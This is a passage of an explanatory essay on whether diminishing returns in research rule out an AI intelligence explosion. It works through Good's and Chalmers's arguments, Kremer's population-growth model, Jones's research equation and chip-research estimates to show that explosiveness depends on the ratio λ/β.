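# Diminishing Returns and the Possibility of an Intelligence Explosion

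## The argument for an intelligence explosion and the objection from diminishing returns

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI and get better at doing so with each improvement, so that their abilities grow at an accelerating pace to far beyond any person's. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). If progress speeds itself up, years of progress might happen within months, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warns that safety research and society's ability to respond could fall behind. AI already does some of the work of improving AI. Ord's examples include writing code for new AI systems and finding a more efficient algorithm for multiplying matrices.

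The best-known objection comes from the economics of research. Discoveries get harder as a field matures, so a given amount of research produces less progress than it once did, and machines that improve machines should face the same difficulty. The outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than research gets harder. Sceptics therefore conclude too quickly when they say, as they often do, that the process must fade, and so do opponents who often say it must run away just because AI would be improving AI.

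### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and declined to guess what principles they would use.

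With its unstated steps filled in, the argument looks like this:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design a machine better than any that people could design, and hence better than itself.
3. Each machine in the series can do the same in its turn, and the improvements do not shrink away.
4. The steps follow one another quickly.
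5. Therefore machine intelligence will soon leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's passage covers the start of the series. Ord points out that it only implies that the process repeats, and repetition alone is not enough for an explosion. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied the missing assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designer can always produce a successor 10 percent more intelligent again, the gains compound.

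Chalmers regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument, and thinks its defenders can weaken it. It need not hold for every possible machine or continue to hold indefinitely. It need only hold for enough steps to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred. A hundred increases of 10 percent would multiply the starting level by nearly 14,000, though what that means for intelligence depends entirely on the scale. Chalmers concedes that the argument can fail on a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one.

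The claim about speed needs separate support. A series of machines could improve without end, but this would not be an explosion if each step took longer than the one before. Chalmers supports the claim by assuming that the machines run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

### The objection

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish, near the surface, take minutes to catch, but the rest are shrewder and swim deeper, so catching one takes hours, then days or weeks. Drug research has followed this pattern. In the 1950s the US Food and Drug Administration approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation; by the 2000s it approved fewer than one. Thorstad expects artificial researchers to face diminishing returns too, because the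 remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

The objection is that each improvement in Good's series yields a smaller next one. Chalmers gives the example that a 10 percent increase in intelligence might yield only a 5 percent increase at the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. If the halving continues, every generation is still more intelligent than its designer, as Good said it would be, but there is no explosion because the machines never rise more than about 21 percent above their starting level.

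So the sceptic accepts that a better designer can make a better machine, but disputes that the improvements stay the same size. The defender can dispute the inference from the drug figures, which measure progress per dollar. Total progress also depends on how much companies spent. Thorstad notes in a footnote that diminishing research productivity is a claim about what fixed research inputs yield, not about the inputs that artificial agents supply. In Good's scenario those inputs are not fixed, because a better machine does more or better research than its predecessor. Diminishing returns therefore make each improvement smaller than the last only if research effort stays the same or grows too slowly to compensate.

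That is where the two sides part. One looks at what a unit of research buys, the other at how many units there are.

### Returns and feedback in a savings account

Suppose a bank pays 5 percent a year on a deposit of $1,000. An owner who takes out the interest each year receives $50 a year, or $1,000 over twenty years, and the deposit never changes. An owner who leaves the interest in earns $50 in the first year and $52.50 in the second, because the first $50 now earns interest too. After twenty years that account holds about $2,650.

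The bank offers the same terms whether a saver takes the interest out or leaves it in. Leaving it in creates feedback, also called reinvestment, because the output of the process, interest, becomes an input to the same process. For AI, taking the interest out would correspond to selling each improved system to customers while people kept doing the research. Leaving it in would correspond to using each improved system to help develop the next one.

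The marginal return is the extra output from one more unit of input. Here the input is the balance and the output is a year's interest, so one more dollar brings five more cents, however large the balance. If the bank instead pays 5 percent on the first $1,000 but only 4 percent on every dollar above that, returns to the balance diminish. Even so, if an owner starts with $1,000 and leaves the interest in, the balance grows by more each year: $50, then $52, then $54.08.

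Growth does slow, however, from 5 percent to 4.95 to 4.91, and it keeps falling towards 4 percent. This account has feedback but no runaway growth, so feedback alone does not guarantee an explosion.

Elasticity expresses the same comparison in percentages, as the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 percent change in an input. Under the bank's original terms, a 1 percent larger balance earns 1 percent more interest, so the elasticity is exactly one. Under the new terms, a 1 percent increase in a $2,000 balance earns only about 0.9 percent more interest, so the elasticity there is about 0.9. If the bank instead paid a higher rate on larger balances, say 5 percent at $1,000 and 10 percent at $2,000, the elasticity would be above one, and an account whose owner left the interest in would grow by a larger percentage each year.

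The comparison with research is limited because the account has only one input, its balance. Diminishing returns to the balance therefore determine how the account grows. Research depends on both effort and existing technology, and when these grow together, progress can accelerate even though returns to each alone diminish.

### Doubling times

Words like "accelerating" are ambiguous because growth can be measured in absolute or relative terms. A rise from 1 to 2 is equal to a rise from 2 to 3 in absolute terms, but to a rise from 2 to 4 in relative terms. Thorstad notes that exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense, since its percentage rate never changes, and that it can be rather slow. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, but twenty years with a doubling every two years.

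The differences are easy to see in the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to become twice as large. Suppose four accounts each start with $1,000 and first double after ten years. In the first, the owner adds $100 a year and earns no interest. In the second, the bank pays about 7 percent interest, compounded continuously, and the owner withdraws nothing. The other two accounts are hypothetical, and their rates also start at about 7 percent. In the third, the rate rises by 7 percentage points each time the balance doubles, to 14, 21 and 28 percent. In the fourth, the rate doubles each time the balance does, to 14, 28 and 56 percent.

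| | $100 added each year | Constant rate | Rate rises by 7 points per doubling | Rate doubles per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of growth | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential | Faster than exponential |
| 1st doubling | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 2nd doubling | 20 years | 10 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| 3rd doubling | 40 years | 10 years | 3.3 years | 2.5 years |
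| 4th doubling | 80 years | 10 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |
| 5th doubling | 160 years | 10 years | 2 years | 0.63 years |
| Total for ten doublings | 10,230 years | 100 years | 29.3 years | 19.98 years |
| Total for all doublings, without end | infinite | infinite | infinite | 20 years |

Under linear growth, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes the same amount of time. When growth is faster than exponential, the doublings get shorter.

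Growth is explosive if its percentage rate rises as the level rises, with outside inputs held fixed. Both of the imaginary accounts grow explosively. Outside inputs must be held fixed because increasing them can also speed up growth, as when an owner deposits ever larger sums into an ordinary account. That speedup would not be evidence that the process accelerates itself.

The two explosive accounts differ in the table's last row. When the rate doubles each time, the doubling times are 10, 5, 2.5 years and so on, and their sum stays below 20 years however many are added. The formula therefore gives an infinite balance at the twenty-year mark. This is a finite-time singularity, a definite date at which a quantity in a model becomes infinite. When the rate rises by 7 points each time, the doubling times also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their sum grows without limit, so the balance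 becomes enormous but remains finite on every date.

Ord stresses the distinction because it is lost in the equation economists usually use for such processes. In that equation the speed of growth is the level raised to some fixed power, and growth faster than exponential always ends in a singularity. Other equations allow faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, and the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but the measure would still be finite at every date.

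### What a singularity in a model means

One well-known prediction of a finite-time singularity placed it in November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They assumed that people, unlike fruit flies in a milk bottle, can communicate and join forces against nature, so a larger population grows at a higher percentage rate. The curve they derived from this explosive feedback loop fit the estimates with a typical error of about 7 percent and reached infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years. The paper's title gives the date as Friday, 13 November. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster picked the day because it was his birthday.

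On this curve the doubling time is always about half the time left before the date. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives rough values of 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. When the day came, the population was a little over 8 billion. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's projections were fairly accurate from the 1960s through the 1980s and began to grow less accurate around 1993. Cohen's explanation is that people chose to have fewer children, which the equation had no term for.

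Von Foerster probably never expected population growth to continue until "doomsday". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads the 1960 paper as partly tongue in cheek and thinks its real suggestion was that social, biological or ecological limits would check the growth first. The 1960 paper itself discusses a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat for population that would lower the average family to just over two children.

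World population did grow faster than exponentially for a long time, even though the trend eventually failed. An ordinary exponential, which has a constant doubling time, would have described that period badly. But the accelerating curve's good fit over two millennia was no evidence that it would hold for the next thirty years.

Models of an intelligence explosion should be read the same way. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the modelled quantity to become infinite. Researchers usually expect the model to stop matching reality at some point before the date, perhaps because AI approaches a ceiling. Physicists treat singularities in much the same way, as signs that a model must break down there and that some effect it leaves out must take over. How much the breakdown matters depends on when it happens. In the last column of the table, an account that followed the formula until a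 week before the twenty-year mark and then stopped growing would hold about a thousand times its original balance.

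## What "diminishing returns" can mean, and why none of its meanings excludes feedback

People use "diminishing returns" for at least five different claims about research and AI, so an argument can give good evidence for one claim but draw a conclusion that depends on another. Each claim relates an input to an output. We can distinguish the claims by their inputs, their outputs, and what each would imply for growth if it alone were true.

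### Five claims under one name

Suppose a laboratory doubles its staff overnight. Some new researchers will try ideas their colleagues are already trying, and everyone will spend more time coordinating, so the work goes less than twice as fast. Ord calls this the stepping-on-toes effect. The duplication parameter, λ, measures it. When research effort at a given time rises by 1 percent, progress speeds up by λ percent. If λ is 0.5, a staff four times as large works only twice as fast. But λ doesn't determine how large the staff will be later, and progress still keeps speeding up if the staff keeps growing.

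A different claim is that ideas get harder to find. The input is again research effort, but the output is a proportional improvement in the technology level, A. For AI software, researchers usually measure A by how much less compute (computing work) a better program needs to reach the same performance. The difficulty parameter, β, measures how quickly improvement gets harder: with research effort fixed, a 1 percent rise in A lowers the percentage growth rate of A by β percent. If β is 1, constant research effort adds the same absolute amount to A every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Ideas have become harder to find in computer chips, and the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found the same tendency in other fields. The claim alone implies that percentage growth keeps slowing if research effort is constant, but not that progress stops or that effort stays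 constant.

Critics of AI also point out that test scores rise only with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. On an imaginary test where a tenfold increase adds 10 points, going from 40 to 50 takes ten times the compute, and going from 40 to 60 takes a hundred times. If compute grows exponentially, the score rises in a straight line. The pace of AI research need not follow the same pattern, because test scores don't measure how much research a model can do. If a model that scored 10 points higher could do ten times as much research, the amount of research would rise in proportion to compute.

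Each increase in intelligence may also add less than the one before to results people care about in the outside world, such as accurate forecasts. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow exponentially, so a forecaster who measures ten times as precisely can forecast only a few days further ahead. Ord adds that even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could still lose a game that heavily favoured the other side. Such limits might keep a very intelligent system from changing the world much, but they hold back its work on better AI only to the extent that AI research resembles weather forecasting.

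Finally, some people mean that there is a ceiling, a level that no amount of effort can exceed, like 100 percent on an exam. For AI, the ceiling might come from the physics of silicon chips or from gaps in the training data. A ceiling is easy to confuse with growing difficulty, because both can make improvements shrink. But shrinking improvements don't prove that there is a ceiling. Chalmers's series, in which each gain is half the last, does have one, but gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink, and their sum eventually passes any number. If there is a ceiling, growth must end, but it may end at a very high level and after a long acceleration.

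### Returns and reinvestment vary independently

All five claims concern what an input yields, whereas feedback depends on what people then do with the yield. For example, an imaginary farmer starts by sowing 10 sacks of grain. The seed is the input, and the harvest, also measured in sacks, is the output.

| | No reinvestment: the farmer sows 10 sacks every year and sells the rest | Reinvestment: the farmer sows half of each harvest |
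|---|---|---|
| **Returns do not diminish:** land is unlimited, and every sack of seed yields 4 | The harvest stays at 40 | The harvest doubles every year: 40, 80, 160, 320 |
| **Returns diminish:** there is one field, where the first 10 sacks yield 4 each, the next 10 yield 3, the next 10 yield 2, the next 10 yield 1, and any more yield nothing | The harvest stays at 40 | Growth slows and then stops: 40, 70, 95, 100 |

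The row depends on the land, and the column depends on what the farmer does with the harvest. Clearing new land would move the farm up a row without changing how much of the harvest the farmer sows. If the farmer stopped selling grain, the farm would move to the right, but the soil would not change. So evidence of diminishing returns cannot rule out feedback.

As with the savings account, feedback does not guarantee runaway growth, because both farms on the right have it and one of them stalls. But growth in the lower right cell can also speed up when people reinvest in a better method of farming as well as in seed.

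### Kremer's model of human history

Human history may be a real case. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) models it as a loop in which better technology feeds more people, and more people have more ideas.

Technology affects population through the food supply. Output depends on technology, labour and land, and the amount of land is fixed. If land accounts for a third of output, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, doubling the population with the same technology raises output by only 59 percent, so income per person falls. Kremer assumes, as Malthus did, that population grows when income per person is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. Better technology therefore increases the population rather than income per person. With a land share of one third, doubling the level of technology supports eight times as many people at the same income.

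People improve technology by inventing things. In the simplest version, each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, and everyone can use an invention without leaving less of it for others. If each invention improves technology by a fixed percentage, doubling the population doubles technology's percentage growth rate. Population grows with technology, so its growth rate doubles too, and each doubling of the population takes half as long as the last.

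If ideas get harder to find, with β equal to 1, each doubling of technology halves the percentage by which one person's inventions improve it. But the doubling also makes the population eight times as large, so technology's percentage growth rate quadruples. In this version of the model, the growth rate is proportional to population raised to the power 1 − β/3. It rises over time if β is below 3, stays constant if β equals 3, and falls if β is above 3. Growth can therefore speed up even though the model has diminishing returns to both labour on the land and research effort.

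Kremer combined the long historical record with modern growth rates to estimate how much harder ideas get to find. The result corresponds to a β of 0.6 and a λ of 1.2. A λ above one is unusual, since it means that each person invents more when there are more people. Kremer mentions closer intellectual contact and greater specialisation as possible reasons. The estimate depends on the assumption that population growth was proportional to population for most of history.

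Kremer's figures, which start a million years ago, show world population growth speeding up. Population grew by less than 0.00073 percent a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, by 0.037 percent from then to the year 1, and by 0.073 percent from the year 1 to 1600. In the 1960s it grew by about 2 percent a year. Across the whole record, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

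A separate test compares regions that were isolated for thousands of years. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and largely cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the much smaller Flinders Island from one another. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with their cities and elaborate calendars. Australia's hunter-gatherers came next, then the Tasmanians, who lacked the boomerang and the ability to make fire. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer calculates a 1 in 120 chance of the five falling into this order at random. But there are only five cases, and the regions differed in more than size.

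### How the loop broke

In the simple model, population grows faster and faster until it becomes infinite. Kremer's fuller version limits how many children people can have. As technological progress sped up, population could no longer keep pace, and incomes rose. Rising incomes had sped up population growth when people were poor, but at higher incomes they led people to have fewer children, perhaps because higher wages meant giving up more pay to spend time raising them, or because people had more education. By raising incomes, the acceleration therefore helped to end itself.

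This change is the demographic transition. David Roodman noted in a 2020 analysis for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, that world population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had since fallen by half. Humanity moved from the right-hand column of the table towards the left as people stopped turning higher output into more people. The equation for research in Kremer's model is the same before and after the transition. Population growth slowed because reinvestment changed, and explaining the slowdown in the model doesn't require a new fall in the returns to research.

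Rich societies reinvest part of their output in machines, education and research, as well as in children. Roodman illustrates what can follow with an imaginary economy. It starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. In the next generation, people can invest four times as much. Each input rises from 2 units to 6, and output rises to 36, a ninefold increase after the earlier fourfold one.

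Proportional improvements in technology get harder here too. One unit of investment per year adds one unit of technology per generation, whatever the current level of technology, so going from 2 to 4 costs twice as much as going from 1 to 2. The economy accelerates anyway, because output rises faster than the cost of improvement. Roodman makes the same point about computer chips, where extra speed is getting more expensive but the world can spend more on it than ever before.

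### The quality of the ancient data

The main objection to Kremer's account of history is that nobody knows how many people lived in ancient times. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A single jump in growth fits the record at least as well as a long acceleration. Kremer's statistical test does not reliably distinguish the two, because a history with no growth until 1700 and steady 2 percent growth afterwards would also show faster growth at larger populations.

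Most of Kremer's figures for the period since 10,000 BC come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of population history. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examined how McEvedy and Jones arrived at their numbers. They wrote that there was nothing on which to base a calculation for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century, but gave population totals anyway. They entered the same growth between the years 1 and 1000 for 35 percent of countries. They also defended a low world total for the year 1 partly by arguing that it fitted the exponential curve they expected.

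Kremer had anticipated part of this problem. If the atlas's compilers filled gaps with exponential curves, they built in a constant growth rate, which makes acceleration harder to find. But smoothing can also help the model by hiding long periods in which population stood still or fell. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who commented on Garfinkel's essay, noted that the acceleration after the year 1 depends on the population estimate for that year, that an error of a factor of 1.5 would matter, and that the real error could easily be larger.

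Archaeologists have since tried to replace such guesses with counts of radiocarbon dates. Larger populations leave behind more material to date, so the number of dates from a period roughly indicates how many people were alive. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, used 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the population there grew by about 0.04 percent a year, with many short-term ups and downs but no long-term acceleration. Farming societies in Europe grew at the same rate. At that rate, a population doubles about every 1,700 years, or about four times in those 7,000 years. In the simplest version of Kremer's model, four doublings should have raised the growth rate sixteenfold.

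The same kind of data can seem more favorable to feedback. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024), in *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, studied eight regions and found waves in which growth sped up as population rose, then slowed again, including ten waves in Europe over the last 8,000 years. This would fit a feedback loop that started and stalled many times, but it is weak evidence for one. The researchers picked out periods of expansion, and any expansion from a standstill has to speed up at first. Christiano also doubts that radiocarbon dates can track growth at all when people are changing how they live and what they leave behind.

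Defenders of long-run acceleration reply that growth can accelerate without following Kremer's exact pattern. In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman points out that a growth rate proportional to any positive power of the economy's size produces a finite-time singularity. Kremer's power for population is about 1, while Roodman's estimate for world output since 10,000 BC is about 0.55. Christiano adds that the figures since 1500, which are the most reliable, fit continuous acceleration much better than a few periods of constant growth.

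But Roodman's model also fits those centuries poorly. When Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated later growth, the real economy of 1820 was larger than in about 95 percent of the simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also unexpectedly high given earlier data, and those since 1990 were unexpectedly low. Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes. The speedup around the Industrial Revolution is well established, but it is uncertain whether growth accelerated smoothly over ten thousand years. This uncertainty is about how closely history followed Kremer's loop, and it doesn't affect the loop's mathematics, in which growth accelerates although ideas get harder to find.

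### Growth on different scales

Intelligence has no natural unit, unlike population, where everyone agrees what "twice as many people" means. Words like "linear", "exponential" and "diminishing" may therefore describe the scale used to measure intelligence more than intelligence itself.

A chess player's Elo rating is a logarithm of an underlying strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. If a chess program gains 50 points every year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a third each year. Ord observes that people who call progress in computer chess merely linear could just as well call it exponential. This ambiguity is a difficulty for the computer scientist Ed Felten's argument against an explosion, which starts from chess ratings.

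Rescaling can even turn acceleration into slowdown. For example, the monthly growth of the earlier measure of AI ability went from 10 to 20 to 30 percent. The logarithm of that measure grows roughly as the square of time, so the logarithm's percentage growth rate falls every month. By the usual definition, growth is explosive on the original scale but not on the logarithmic one, although the AI systems are the same.

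A finite-time singularity is harder to remove. Suppose A starts at 1 and rises at a rate of A^1.5 per year, and let I be the natural logarithm of A. Then I rises at a rate of A^1.5/A = A^0.5, which equals e^(0.5 I). The solutions are A = 1/(1 − t/2)² and I = −2 ln(1 − t/2), where t is the time in years, and both become infinite at t = 2.

| Years | A | I |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.39 |
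| 1.5 | 16 | 2.77 |
| 1.75 | 64 | 4.16 |
| 1.875 | 256 | 5.55 |
| 2 | infinite | infinite |

From each row to the next, A quadruples while I gains only about 1.39. But each step takes half as long as the one before, so both become infinite after two years. Someone watching only the percentage growth rate of I would have little warning, because that rate falls for about the first 15 months and rises only in the last nine.

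The same holds for any rescaling that keeps infinity at infinity. If a measure grows past every finite level by a certain date, so does its logarithm. But some rescalings turn infinity into an ordinary number. Suppose the share of tasks a system completes correctly rises from 90 percent to 99 percent to 99.9 percent. The average number of tasks per mistake then rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. If the share reaches 100 percent on a definite date, the number of tasks per mistake becomes infinite on that date, even though nothing impossible has happened.

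Ord warns that a popular measure of AI progress behaves somewhat like this. The research organisation METR estimates an AI system's "time horizon", which is the length of the longest tasks it can do reliably enough, measured by how long they would take a person. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kind of tasks METR uses, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and another system might do the same tasks with far less compute.

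Measuring technology by the compute it saves avoids some of these problems, because a doubling can then be defined as reaching the same performance with half the compute. But efficiency is not the same as intelligence. Ord notes that even with unlimited compute, systems that learn as today's do might not master tasks whose answers nobody has a clear way to grade.

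## When growth accelerates although returns diminish

Growth accelerates in both Kremer's model and Roodman's imaginary economy, even though ideas get harder to find. An equation that economists have used since the 1990s to describe many kinds of research shows how much harder finding ideas can become before growth stops accelerating.

### Jones's equation

Around 1990, economists led by Paul Romer built models in which researchers produce ideas and ideas make the economy grow. In those models, doubling the number of researchers doubles the percentage growth rate. Industrialised countries had already run something like the experiment. Over the previous decades they had employed more and more researchers, but their economies had not grown correspondingly faster. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this record contradicts the models, and changed Romer's equation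 to fit it. In the terms used here, the new equation is:

rate of improvement in A = c × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the technology level, R is research effort and c is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

percentage growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

The parameters λ and β measure two kinds of diminishing returns. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, a laboratory that doubles its research effort speeds up progress by only 52 percent, because 2^0.6 is about 1.52. If the technology level doubles while effort stays the same, the percentage growth rate falls by 24 percent, because 2^(−0.4) is about 0.76.

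Romer's model is the case where β is zero and ideas never get harder to find. When β is between zero and one, each researcher adds more units of technology as the field advances, but a smaller percentage. When β is above one, both the units and the percentage fall. Many papers write the exponent 1 − β as φ, so a φ of 0.6 is the same as a β of 0.4.

The equation doesn't specify where research effort comes from, which matters as much as β does. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) works out what happens if the number of researchers shrinks because people have too few children. Suppose technology starts out growing at 1 percent a year, λ is one, and the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year. Even if β is zero, so that ideas never get harder to find, technology stagnates, never exceeding about 2.7 times its starting level. If β is 3, the limit is about 1.6 times.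 But if the number of researchers grows steadily, technology can keep growing exponentially even with a β of 3, when ideas get much harder to find.

If a country makes a one-time, permanent increase in the share of its people who do research, growth jumps and then drifts back towards its old rate. Jones calculates that growth of 2 percent would take 14 years to fall halfway to a long-run rate of 1 percent if β is 3, and 203 years if β is 0.2. A company that replaced its researchers with a larger but fixed number of AI systems would get a boost of this kind, which could last a long time without any feedback.

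### Letting AI do the research

Now suppose AI does all the research on AI software, and the stock of chips never changes. Because A measures how much compute better software saves, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. If the developers keep devoting the same share of their chips to research, R is proportional to A. Replacing R with A in Jones's equation, and absorbing the factor of proportionality into the constant, gives:

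rate of improvement in A = constant × A^λ × A^(1−β) = constant × A^(1+λ−β)

The percentage growth rate is therefore proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises with A if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. So growth is explosive exactly when r = λ/β is greater than one.

When software gets 1 percent better, AI supplies 1 percent more research effort, which speeds up progress by λ percent. But the next improvement is also harder to find, which slows progress by β percent. Progress therefore accelerates with each improvement if λ is larger than β, and slows if λ is smaller.

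This condition can hold even when adding researchers brings diminishing returns (λ < 1) and ideas get harder to find (β > 0). For example, growth is explosive when λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4. The table compares this case with two others. In all three, the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | β = 0.4, AI does the research | β = 0.8, AI does the research | β = 0.4, research effort is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
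| Growth rate proportional to | A^0.2 | A^(−0.2) | A^(−0.4) |
| Each doubling, compared with the one before | 13% less time | 15% more time | 32% more time |
| 1st doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd doubling | 10.4 months | 13.8 months | 15.8 months |
| 3rd doubling | 9.1 months | 15.8 months | 20.9 months |
| 4th doubling | 7.9 months | 18.2 months | 27.6 months |
| 5th doubling | 6.9 months | 20.9 months | 36.4 months |
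| Total for ten doublings | 5.8 years | 20 years | 47 years |

The percentages follow from the exponents. In the left-hand column, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.149, so the next doubling takes 1/1.149, or 87 percent, as long. In the middle column, each doubling divides the growth rate by 1.149, so the next takes 1.149 times as long. In the right-hand column, no extra research effort offsets the growing difficulty, so each doubling takes 2^0.4, or 1.32, times as long as the last.

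The left-hand and right-hand columns have the same λ and β, so looking only at how much progress each unit of effort yields would show no difference between them. Yet improving the software about a thousandfold (ten doublings) takes eight times as long when effort is fixed as when AI supplies it. The middle column also has feedback, but the extra research effort that better software brings in is not enough to make up for a β of 0.8.

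The doubling times in the left-hand column never add up to more than about 7.7 years, however many doublings are included. The equation therefore predicts infinite growth by that point, which is called a finite-time singularity. This happens whenever r exceeds one, and the equation must stop describing real growth before then.

The assumption that R is proportional to A could be wrong in either direction. Better software might make each AI researcher more capable as well as cheaper to run, so that doubling A more than doubles effective effort. Or research might depend on something that better software can't supply, such as experiments on large numbers of chips. If R is proportional to A^s, a 1 percent improvement in software speeds up research by s × λ percent, and growth is explosive when s × r exceeds one. In Kremer's model, s is 3 because doubling technology supports eight times as many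 people, so when λ is one, growth accelerates for any β below 3.

### Measuring r from steady growth

To use the condition, one needs to know r, and the research record can supply it even for a field where nobody has automated anything. Suppose a technology has improved by the same percentage every year while research effort has also grown by a constant percentage. For the growth rate of A to stay constant, the push from extra effort must exactly cancel the drag from greater difficulty:

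λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A

Rearranging this gives:

r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R

So r is the percentage by which technology improves for each 1% growth in research effort. If effort grows at a steady rate, the total of all past effort eventually grows at that rate too, and technology grows r times as fast. Technology therefore doubles r times whenever total past effort doubles. If r is 2, for instance, it doubles twice.

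If AI does the research, each doubling of the software doubles research effort, and each doubling of research effort produces r doublings of the software. One is therefore a natural threshold for r, because above it each doubling of the software leads to more than one further doubling.

The formula does not require a separate value for λ, which helps because λ is hard to measure. Steady growth in a field can come from high values of both λ and β or from low values of both, with the same ratio in either case. Economists who quote a β from this kind of evidence have usually assumed that λ is one. If λ were 0.6 instead, the true β would be 40 percent lower and r would be unchanged.

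### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The most influential measurements come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* tests whether β is zero, as it is in Romer's model. If it were, the percentage growth rate of a technology would rise and fall with the number of researchers working on it. The paper therefore compares a measure of progress with a measure of research effort, first for the US economy as a whole and then for a series of individual products, industries and groups of firms.

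For the whole economy, progress means growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more workers and machines don't explain. For chips, it means growth in the number of transistors that fit on one. Other case studies use crop yields, deaths from cancer and heart disease, and the accounts of individual companies. Effort is research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers. This gives an "effective number of researchers", the number that the money could have hired, even if some of it paid for laboratory equipment.

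In every area Bloom and colleagues examined, research effort had risen faster than it would have needed to if β were zero. Chips are the best-known case. From the early 1970s into the 2010s, the number of transistors on a chip followed Moore's law, doubling about every two years, or growing about 35 percent a year. But they found that each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers at the end of that period as at the start.

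An eighteenfold increase over about 43 years is growth of only 6.7 percent a year. Dividing chip density's annual growth of 35 percent by 6.7 percent gives an r of about 5, or a β of about 0.2 if λ is one. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with about five doublings of chip density, a factor of 32. This standard example of ideas getting harder to find, which people often cite as evidence that technological progress must run down, is far on the explosive side of the threshold. If better chips had supplied proportionally more chip research, and nothing else had limited progress, each doubling of density would have taken about 43 percent less time than the one before.

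Better chips added little to the effort that went into chip research, so chip progress did not explode. A chip with twice as many transistors did not do the work of twice as many engineers. Research effort grew by 6.7 percent a year because companies such as Intel, Samsung and TSMC spent more on researchers, while transistor density grew five times as fast.

In the US economy as a whole, by contrast, productivity growth has been stable or falling since the 1930s, while research effort has grown more than twentyfold. With λ equal to one, that corresponds to a β of about 3.1, so r is about 0.32. Doubling cumulative research effort therefore raises productivity by only about 25 percent. For corn and soybeans, Jones reports β values of around 6 or 7, which put r at about 0.15. If technology in any of these areas did its own research, with research effort proportional to the level of technology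 and no other feedback, its growth would still slow down.

| | β, if λ is one | r | Technology after a doubling of cumulative effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | about 0.2 | about 5 | 32 times as high |
| US economy | about 3.1 | about 0.32 | 25% higher |
| Corn and soybeans | about 6 to 7 | about 0.15 | 11% higher |

All these fields have diminishing returns, but they differ by a factor of more than 30 in the quantity that determines whether feedback would be explosive. So evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, in AI or elsewhere, does little to show whether feedback would be explosive until someone measures how fast they are getting harder to find. Published estimates of this quantity for AI software fall on both sides of one, the threshold for explosive feedback.

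### How far to trust the figure for chips

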